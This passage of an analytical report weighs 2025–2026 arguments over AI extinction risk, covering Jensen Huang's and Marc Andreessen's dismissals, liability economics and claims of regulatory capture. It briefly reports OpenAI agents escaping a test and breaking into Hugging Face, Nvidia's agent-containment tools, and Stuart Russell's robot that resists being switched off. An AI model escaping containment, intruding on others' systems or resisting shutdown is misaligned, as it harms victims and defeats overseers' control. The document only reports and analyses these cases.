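Huang first objected to warnings about jobs. In 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs. That June, Fortune (2025) reported that Huang dismissed the forecast but accepted that some employees would feel the effects.

On Joe Rogan's podcast in December, Huang called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely", according to *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025). He argued that stronger systems were also becoming safer because developers were using new computing power to make AI more accurate and easier to control. That is plausible for ordinary errors, since a model makes fewer of them when it has time to check its work, but a system with the wrong goal would use the extra power to pursue that goal more effectively.

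Huang was at his most conciliatory in January 2026. On the podcast *No Priors* he said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*. He granted that "a lot of very sensible things are being said" by the pessimists, PC Gamer reported. But he objected that if 90% of the messages are about the end of the world, people will be too scared to invest in making AI safer and more useful. In the spring he said that people who warn of an apocalypse are trying to help but that their predictions will backfire (Ma, 2026).

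Huang's own figures count against the point about investment. In September he said that $500 billion of venture capital had gone into AI companies in six months, according to *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* (董静, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

By July, Huang was blunter, telling Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and that "science fiction" should not drive policy. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he also wanted officials to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and to avoid restrictions based on scenarios that had not materialised. He argued that too much fear would slow AI adoption and weaken America's competitive position.

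At a G20 event in early September, Huang told governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than "hypothetical, theoretical harm", according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. He compared AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced. But cars became safer partly because of regulation. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads by 1966, when Congress passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles. The law responded to actual harm, as Huang recommends, but it came only after decades of deaths.

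### The CBS interview and the weeks around it

On 14 September President Trump telephoned Huang, who was onstage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called AI fear a hoax. Huang did not adopt the word and said only that apocalyptic predictions had no grounding in science, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He also said that an estimate of a 10% risk of extinction was made up. According to Huxiu's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), he wanted engineers to investigate real accidents, find the root cause and change their procedures, and he proposed that outsiders evaluate the labs much as auditors check a company's accounts.

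The next day Huang spoke at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Amodei had used the same stage earlier to ask the industry to check its own record. Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reported that Huang's advice was to run as fast as you can and that he said, "We don't need any new laws." This is hard to reconcile with his proposal for auditors. Listed companies in the United States are audited because the law has required it since the 1930s. Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered for outside evaluation, but requiring every lab to pass an audit would need a new law.

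CBS News broadcast Huang's fullest statement on Sunday 20 September. He put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also called concerns about AI safety legitimate but objected to how industry leaders voiced them. He said their dire warnings had no basis in science, that "scaring people is unnecessary", and that they should put engineers to work on safety and verification instead. It made no sense to him that the people building AI would frighten the public about it, so he concluded that they had "ulterior reasons", though he did not know what those were.

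Huang told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Amodei could agree with that, but the two men disagree about how fast is too fast and whether each company can be left to judge for itself. Huang had said earlier that a company that felt out of control should pause or pace its work.

He then said companies should answer for their conduct under existing law before legislators write new rules for AI. He thought the labs were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" rather than really seeking new legislation. He urged viewers not to let the "doomsday narrative" bring about that relief.

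Three days later *The New York Times* released a long podcast interview in which Ezra Klein pressed Huang on the weak points of his case. According to 冷眸's *黄仁勋最新访谈：美国真正该担心的，不是中国模型更强* (2026), Klein asked what should happen if the labs could not tell whether their AI was safe, and whether competition would stop them from slowing down. Huang replied that these are "companies with agency" and that nobody forces them to release a product they think is unsafe. If they could not contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) quotes him at length.

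That goes further than Amodei or Altman, who both reject a halt, but it depends on a condition that Huang does not think the labs meet. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July, so withholding a product from sale would not have prevented that incident. Huang treats such escapes as engineering failures. On 28 September Nvidia released software and hardware to contain agents. OpenShell limits the files, networks and passwords an agent can reach, and Sentry, which runs on separate Nvidia processors, stops agents that try to leave. An Nvidia vice-president said the system "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face. Announcing it, Huang said that society would realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety". He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to CBS News' *Trump, tech leaders and investors cheer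 Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026).

Huang's most demanding proposal is that AI labs gradually reverse how they divide their effort between new capabilities and safety evaluation. He told Klein that Nvidia puts 80% of its development work into verification, which means checking that a chip does what it should. He estimated that AI labs put about 80% into new capabilities and 20% into safety evaluation. With a fixed budget, a lab that reversed this ratio would cut its capability work to a quarter of its present size, a much greater slowdown than Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks.

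Chipmakers can compare a chip with an exact specification, but nobody has a specification that complete for what an AI system should do. A division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million in 1994, and anyone with a calculator could confirm that the answers were wrong.

### What relief from existing law would mean

American AI companies are already subject to several kinds of law. People injured by a defective product or a careless company can sue for damages, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Together these laws penalize recklessness but let the company, which knows its product best, decide how to avoid it.

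In remarks to CBS, Huang told Klein that he had never before heard a chief executive ask for exemption from antitrust and product-liability law in order to control his own pace, 董静 reported. The most persuasive reading of this remark is that warnings about AI could reduce the labs' legal risk. If the labs persuade Congress that AI is too dangerous for ordinary rules, Congress might let them coordinate with their rivals, and it might also write an official safety checklist that a company could use as a defence after an accident.

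Huang is partly right about antitrust. Amodei did ask the government to permit agreements between labs, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow down, according to TechSpot. But permission to slow down together would not reduce a lab's liability to people it had harmed. None of the three steps Amodei proposed on 12 September would have protected a lab from a claim for damages. Huang's statement that the labs want no new laws is also out of date, since Amodei called for legislation in November.

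### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident after that spending, H is the harm an accident would do, and W is the company's total wealth. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises:

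x + p(x) × H

A company that cares only about money will minimise:

x + p(x) × min(H, W)

If an accident would do less damage than the lab is worth, the lab can pay for all of it, and liability works as Huang says. But suppose a lab worth $1 trillion could have an accident that would do $100 trillion of damage, and spending $20 billion would cut the chance of it from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $500 billion to society but only $5 billion to the lab's shareholders, who can lose no more than the lab's value, so the lab has no financial reason to buy it.

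If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. Executives would die too, so they should have reason to avoid that outcome even without the threat of a lawsuit. But Jacob Coxon complained that people who believed in the danger were racing anyway.

Criminal law has a different gap. The main American anti-hacking statute punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A victim could still sue for negligence. Huang's argument is strongest here because the harm was limited, the victim was identifiable and OpenAI could pay. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so it is well placed to test that argument in court.

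Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in 1957. Private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accident, so the Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy what insurance they could, added $500 million from the government and capped liability at the total. The operators received the kind of relief that Huang warns about. They also needed a federal licence to run a reactor, so the public did not have to rely on lawsuits alone.

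In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggests making liability work better for AI by having courts award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still could. This would keep much of what Huang likes about existing law, but courts or legislators would have to change the rules on when punitive damages apply.

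### A probability of zero

Huang's figure of 0% was for 2030, which makes it easier to defend. Little more than three years remained, and a person can fear AI without expecting it to kill everyone that soon. "0%" is also an ordinary way to say that a danger is too small to worry about, if that is all he meant.

It is an odd figure for an engineer, however. American aviation regulators ask designers to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is likely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They do not ask for zero, because no designer could demonstrate it. Under Bayes' rule, a true zero also makes evidence irrelevant. The probability of a hypothesis H after someone sees evidence E is:

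P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) starts at zero, no evidence E can raise it. Someone who held that view could watch AI agents seize one data centre after another and be no more worried than before. Huang may have meant a probability that rounds to 0%, but anything below 0.5% does that, and 0.5% of eight billion people is 40 million.

Huang's criticism of other people's estimates is stronger. When Klein raised Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang answered that an estimate does not become scientific because a scientist made it. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton himself had told CNN in August that such figures amount to a "wild guess".

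Huang also said the pessimists' track record was "horrible". One of his examples is radiology. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but demand for radiologists has since grown. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI, including a forecast of 0% risk. If nobody can calculate the risk, it is unknown rather than zero. Huang's phrase on Rogan's podcast, "extremely unlikely", was easier to defend.

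### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He argued that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from school and work to raising children, and that human intelligence has given the world its science and medicine. AI, he wrote, would give everyone more intelligence to draw on. He expected every child to have an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist a tireless collaborator. He also expected productivity to rise faster as a result, making goods cheaper and raising wages. He therefore called building AI "a moral obligation".

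Andreessen dismissed extinction as a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code, which people write, own and control, and that it has no more chance of coming alive than a toaster. This is close to LeCun's argument about dominance. Stuart Russell's example of a coffee robot is a reply to both, because the robot resists being switched off without being alive or wanting power. Andreessen also complained that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. Nobody can test extinction itself, but parts of the argument lead to predictions, such as that capable systems will sometimes get around controls to finish an ordinary task.

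Andreessen did fully accept one risk, that criminals and hostile governments will use AI to do harm. He answered, much as Huang later did, that most such acts are already crimes and that defenders can use AI too. He attributed the demand for new restrictions partly to self-interest, comparing its supporters to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October 2023 as a long series of declarations, most of them beginning "We believe". Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing AI that could have saved someone is "a form of murder". He named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death that AI could address. He also listed ideas he regarded as enemies, including existential risk and risk management. Huang would probably not endorse treating these as enemies, given his 80% figure for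 verification.

Andreessen's list of enemies also includes the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He blames it for stopping the spread of nuclear power, which is his best example. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. Caution therefore caused deaths in countries that stopped building reactors and burned coal instead, although nobody could identify the individual victims.

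### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen also wrote in the manifesto that "the techno-capital machine works for us", a line quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He took the term from Nick Land, a British philosopher who described technology and markets as a single process that drives itself, and who did not expect it to serve people.

Effective accelerationism gave such ideas a cheerful tone and a large following on X. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. From 2022 he promoted it anonymously as "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos's name. Andreessen listed that account among the manifesto's "patron saints". Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023. By then he was running Extropic, an AI chip start-up.

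Verdon argues from physics, drawing on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter exposed to a steady source of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and disperse more of it. Living things do this well, and civilisations do it better. Verdon concludes that the universe favours civilisations that grow and use more energy, that they do so through markets and technology, and that people should speed the process up.

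England's proposal is contested, but the conclusion would not follow even if it were correct. Something isn't good just because it tends to happen. A forest fire, for example, also disperses a great deal of energy. The argument does not require human beings either. Verdon and his co-author wrote in their founding notes of 2022 that the movement had no particular allegiance to biological life, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who worries about human extinction. Andreessen disagrees with Verdon here, since he says the machine works for people.

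Verdon's more practical argument, which doesn't rely on thermodynamics, is that safety rules would leave the most powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. He thinks that concentration is more dangerous than having many competing systems. Altman voiced a similar worry in September 2026.

### Competition with China

Andreessen ended his June 2023 essay by arguing that the greatest risk was that China, rather than the West, would achieve global dominance in AI. He wrote that the Chinese government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad. He concluded that the United States should push AI through its economy as fast as possible.

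This is a serious objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, which could hand the lead to less careful developers. It is much weaker against a limit that both countries accept and can verify. It also assumes that whoever wins the race will control the AI they build, and their nationality won't protect anyone if they lose control of it.

Huang differs from Andreessen on this. According to 冷眸, Huang told Klein that AI safety needs cooperation between the United States and China, because an unsafe system in either country would harm everybody. Huang has a commercial reason to want good relations, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China, but his reasoning is sound and resembles Amodei's third step.

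### Weighing delay against an irreversible error

Andreessen is right that delay can kill, and a rough calculation shows how much that matters. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of some eight billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a fraction f of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost f × 60 million lives, while extinction would cost eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than:

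f × 60 million / 8 billion

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay for safety work would have to reduce existential risk by about 0.4 percentage points to be justified. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls below 0.1 points. In the first case, a person who puts the risk at 4% would accept the delay only if they thought it could remove a tenth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at zero would never accept a delay, which is why so much of Huang's case depends on that estimate.

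The calculation probably overstates the harm of a slowdown. Doctors and chemists could still use existing models under a limit on new frontier models, and new drugs would still need years of trials. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Nick Bostrom included them in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

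Other assumptions favour speed. In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered only people already alive and supposed that superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. He compared building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and found that even a considerable risk could be worth taking. He still saw value in a short pause near the end of development, when researchers would have the actual system to study. Amodei argues similarly for slowing down now rather than in 2023.

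The economist Charles Jones weighed faster economic growth against a yearly risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), with mixed results. In one version of his model, people accept roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer. They accept far less risk in versions where extra wealth matters less to people who are already comfortable. The prospect of longer lives makes them willing to accept more risk, so Andreessen's case is stronger when it rests on medicine than on growth.

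Society can also end a delay that turns out to be a mistake, although Andreessen's nuclear example shows how long that may take. American regulators approved no new reactors from 1978 until 2012, when they approved two in Georgia. Both now supply electricity.

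## The charge that extinction warnings are hype or a bid for favourable regulation

Hong reported that Jensen Huang could not say what the AI leaders' "ulterior reasons" were, but other critics have suggested specific motives. Some say the warnings are advertising, because calling AI powerful enough to end civilisation also suggests that it can do useful work for customers. Some suspect regulatory capture, in which some or all firms in an industry shape its rules to serve themselves. These critics expect frightened legislators to demand licences and paperwork that only the largest labs can afford. Others say that non-profits exaggerate the danger because donors give more to fight bigger dangers.

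One of these accusations could be true of a company or charity without the others being true, though critics often treat them as one. The alleged aims can even conflict, because a company that wants businesses to trust its product has a good reason not to tell legislators that the product may cause human extinction.

### Andrew Ng's Senate statement

Andrew Ng made versions of all these accusations in December 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators hosted a forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) granted that some people who promote fears of catastrophe are sincere, but listed several incentives to exaggerate. Large companies would rather not compete with open-source software, which in AI mostly means open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone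 can run or modify them. Licensing or heavy reporting requirements would "pull up the ladder" behind those companies. Non-profits can "create phantoms" and then raise money to fight them. Individuals who warn loudly become well known and earn speaking fees.

According to DailyAI, Ng had already told *The Australian Financial Review* in October that lobbyists were using the fear of extinction as "a weapon" against open source. Ng, who once taught Sam Altman at Stanford, according to Business Insider, blamed the biggest technology companies for spreading a "bad idea". Geoffrey Hinton replied on X that his own departure from Google did not fit a big-tech conspiracy.

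Ng spent most of his statement arguing that governments should instead regulate applications of AI and leave the technology alone. He compared AI to Nikola Tesla's electric motor, a technology whose applications include blenders and electric cars. Regulators can work out what might go wrong with a blender, he argued, but hardly with motors in general. Knowing a motor's horsepower doesn't help much, because a 2-horsepower motor can drive laboratory equipment for making a bioweapon just as a 100-horsepower one can. For the same reason, he objected to rules triggered by the computing power used to train a model, such as those in President Biden's executive order that autumn. He preferred rules that become stricter as a product reaches more people, so that a chatbot with 100 million users would face more requirements than a research project with 100.

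He also asked senators to make the largest platforms disclose more to government agencies, academics and journalists, and to pay agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out which catastrophes are realistic. He was sceptical about the risk from bioweapons. A chatbot gives sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, he wrote, but winning one is still hard, and most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think the same of making a bioweapon. He expected drug companies to produce many cheap new cures before terrorists could design new pathogens, which would give governments some warning. As an illustrative estimate, he put the chance of a rogue AI causing extinction at one in ten million over a century.

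The comparison with motors works well for most uses of AI. A bank and a hospital can run the same language model, and the harm it might do depends on what they use it for. The comparison works less well for agents. Ng described the technology stage as the time when a company is testing a system in its data centre, before anybody outside can use it. OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A rule based on reach would not have covered them, because they had no users. Governments also sometimes treat power as a rough sign of danger. European licensing rules bar younger riders from the most powerful motorcycles, wherever they plan to ride.

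Ng repeated his charge on Bloomberg TV in September 2026, about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused the industry of stoking fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and of doing the same again (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). When Constantin reported on the wave of posts that followed Coxon's, she found people imitating one another and no sign of coordination. She also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act names loss of control in the same paragraph as the cyberattacks and accidents that Ng takes seriously. The Act is evidence of what European legislators believed, but they may have been mistaken.

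### Baptists and bootleggers

On 29 October 2023, days before a British government summit on AI safety, Yann LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture of the industry. He was arguing with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. If those people succeeded, LeCun wrote, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet". He objected to rules for research and development, but not to rules for products such as driving assistance. DailyAI reported that Hassabis told CNBC he disagreed with most of this, and that governments should start discussing superintelligence early while also dealing with misinformation and bias.

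The motive LeCun described was plausible. In a memo leaked earlier that year, a Google employee complained that open-source developers were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. A company in that position might well welcome a law that banned its cheaper competitors.

Marc Andreessen had offered an explanation for this in June. Andreessen (2023) divided supporters of AI restrictions into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that he thought Prohibition had served. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was behind America's moral decline, and the bootleggers stood to get rich selling it once it was illegal (Fortune, 2023). In AI, the Baptists spread a moral panic and the bootleggers take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Andreessen's bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and kept everyone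 else out. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that had been too big to fail grew larger. He also suspects that many apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI.

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, using the example of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists wanted a sober Sabbath, and bootleggers wanted one day a week without legal competition. The two groups could support the same laws without conspiring or even meeting. Yandle's theory explains why some rules pass and last, but not whether the Baptists are right, because the deaths alcohol causes do not depend on whether bootleggers profit from a ban.

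Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a similar argument that does not depend on anyone acting out of self-interest. It blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that concentrate AI in fewer hands and make it less transparent. Sincere people could cause both by accident. If a lab withholds a model because it sincerely thinks the model is too dangerous to publish, outsiders cannot inspect it, and the lab has one fewer competitor.

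In November 2026 LeCun renewed his accusation in a narrower form, that Amodei wants open models banned. None of the three steps Amodei proposed in September was such a ban, but a law can rule out open models without mentioning them. For example, it might require developers to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic can do that by switching off its own servers, but a company that has published its model cannot recall the copies on other people's computers. LeCun is therefore right to consider a rule's effect on open models as well as its supporters' intentions. The inability to recall copies is also the main safety argument against publishing a very dangerous model, and that argument does not depend on Anthropic's interests.

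### Warnings as advertising

Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst said in 2025 that it was "academically disingenuous" of Altman to promote the power of artificial general intelligence (AGI) while warning that it might threaten humanity, according to BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous*. Frosst does not believe that adding computing power will turn a language model into AGI. He cited OpenAI's new GPT-5, which his interviewer thought was worse than the previous model. That example looks weaker now, because AI systems were proving long-standing mathematical conjectures about a year later, but a model can improve a great deal and still fall short of what its seller promised.

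In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter in The Batch, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI, Ng wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, since anything that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". A company can also cast itself as the saviour whose AI, unlike its competitors', will be safe. An essay in Reboot similarly argued that the labs' alignment work amounts to building a product that people will pay for. There is some truth in that, since researchers who worried about safety helped to develop the method of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell.

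One early episode does look like advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than any current chatbot, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Newspapers described it as an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The publicity was useful to a small company, whether or not its staff believed the warning.

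If warnings of danger help sell AI, however, most companies that sell it ought to give them. In late 2024 Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, collected statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that Elon Musk was the only current leader to say explicitly that AI is an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical". Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question. Huang told a *New Yorker* writer that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In 2014 Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought LeCun to help.

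These executives also made large claims for AI. Nadella said it might be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Most companies advertise AI's power without mentioning extinction, so defenders of the advertising theory have to explain why any company would add the warning. It might attract idealistic researchers and some investors, but it also gives regulators a reason to intervene and lawyers something to quote if an accident happens. Lovely attributes Altman's and Amodei's more optimistic tone in 2023 and 2024 mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. Defenders of the theory can answer that both men's companies were preparing to sell shares by September 2026, when the warnings returned. But Amodei was asking for permission to improve his product more slowly, which is an unusual way to attract buyers for shares.

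In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gives three reasons for rejecting the cynical explanations: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". He thinks the dates are decisive. He traces Amodei's concern to an October 2013 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and others, recorded in a 62-page transcript. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could cooperate on safety as their number grew.

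That year Amodei also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how a coalition of labs, working with an international body, might prevent an arms race. According to a *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company would raise more money and win. Amodei was arguing with colleagues in private, which would have done little to promote the company, and his position closely resembles what he proposed in public nine years later.

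This evidence shows that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Claude, but it does not rule out that he has since found the fear useful. In June 2015, as he was founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would most likely end the world but that people would build "great companies" before then. Lovely quotes the remark as a sign of how openly Altman then talked about extinction, but it is equally a sign that belief in the danger need not get in the way of business.

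### What companies did when legislators wrote bills

The accusation of regulatory capture is easier to test, because companies must take positions on bills. The economic reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose every AI developer must spend $5 million a year on compliance. That is 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. If the small company closes, the large one may gain more revenue from its customers than it spent on compliance. A company that wants regulation for this reason should want costs that fall on every developer, or a licence that newcomers will struggle to get.

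Altman came close to asking for favourable regulation in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. This is the best evidence for the charge LeCun and Ng made later that year. But Altman added that the rules should not slow down start-ups and open-source projects. In June 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category, which would have spared the company a good deal of work.

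California's Senate Bill 1047 provided a better test in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so start-ups training smaller models would have had no obligations under it. Developers of the larger models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and pay for yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued them over a catastrophe or an imminent threat of one. The main risk to small companies was that large companies such as Meta, whose open models many of them build on, might stop publishing those models if held responsible for what others did with them. Legislators tried to address this by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on modifying a model responsible for the result.

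Labs that wanted rules to hurt smaller rivals could have supported the bill, but according to Obsolete, OpenAI, Google and Meta "all came out hard against" it. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though he was not certain. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it judged models by their size and cost rather than their use, the same objection Ng had made in his point about horsepower.

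In Andreessen's terms, the "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, supported the state law, but most of the "bootleggers", who stood to profit from regulation, campaigned against it. In May 2025 Altman told senators that making companies get approval in advance, as in Europe, would be "disastrous", which was far from his own proposal of 2023. His testimony weakens the possible reply that OpenAI opposed the state law because it hoped for a federal licence that it could help to design. Ng still made the charge in a 2026 letter in The Batch, where he described "intense efforts" over several years to lobby for laws that would capture regulators or suppress open source.

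Political spending has followed a similar pattern. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules on AI. Its first donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman. Marc Andreessen, who had accused AI executives of seeking regulation, was thus funding a campaign against regulation with one of the most senior of those executives. The super PAC's first targets included Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

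The accusation therefore applies best to Anthropic, but the rules it has favoured are rather light. It endorsed California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025 and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's heavier duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, which includes Anthropic but excludes most newcomers. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised Amodei for asking for too little. He had argued for transparency first and binding rules later, although he himself said governments might need binding rules in less than a year. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a law about transparency alone.

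The bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October 2026 fits the same description. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

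This would have done little to shut out rivals, who could have complied almost as easily as Anthropic. The company would still have gained something by replacing several state laws with a mild national one that it had drafted itself. That is also regulatory capture, in the sense of an industry shaping rules to suit itself, but it benefits the whole industry. The record from 2024 to October 2026 better supports the suspicion that most labs want as little regulation as they can get than LeCun and Ng's accusation that they want too much.

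The exception is Amodei's request that the government permit labs to agree on a pace of development. Newcomers might then have to accept terms set by the largest companies. The legal speed limits Amodei called for in November are also far stricter than the October draft. The capture theory will look weak if Anthropic lobbies for limits that bind it as tightly as its competitors, and much stronger if the limits start just above the level of Anthropic's own models.

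### Money for non-profits

Ng's remark about phantoms could be partly true even if the charities and researchers are all sincere. Donors who fear AI fund researchers who share the fear, and researchers who decide the danger is small will probably look for another subject. After some years, most people who study extinction risk full-time will be people who believe in it. Ng also writes in The Batch that he has seen people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive praise, and become more alarmed over time, partly because they feel they must stay consistent with what they said before.

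The funding is large enough to weaken Alexander's argument from unaffiliated experts a little, since a researcher can be independent of OpenAI and still depend on a donor who expects catastrophe. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are harder to attribute to funding, because both men were famous and secure before they started to warn people in 2023. Alexander also cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics and few of them dependent on grants from effective altruists, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

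In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest for arguments that might change its views on AI, and both $50,000 first prizes went to essays that gave reasons for less alarm. One argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI soon, and the other that human evolution is a bad guide to how AI systems will behave. The prizes were small beside the organisation's other spending on AI, but a charity that was only protecting its income would be unlikely to pay people to prove it wrong.

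Conflicts of interest do exist. In his 2024 letter, Ng pointed to an unnamed prominent backer of SB 1047 who stood to profit from helping companies comply. The description fits Dan Hendrycks, whose group co-sponsored the bill and who also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Hendrycks gave up his shares in the company that summer after critics complained.

Several of the best-known individuals risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon also gave up shares by leaving Anthropic when he did. Speaking fees can be generous, but they would be unlikely to make up for losing shares like these.

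### What the critics stand to gain

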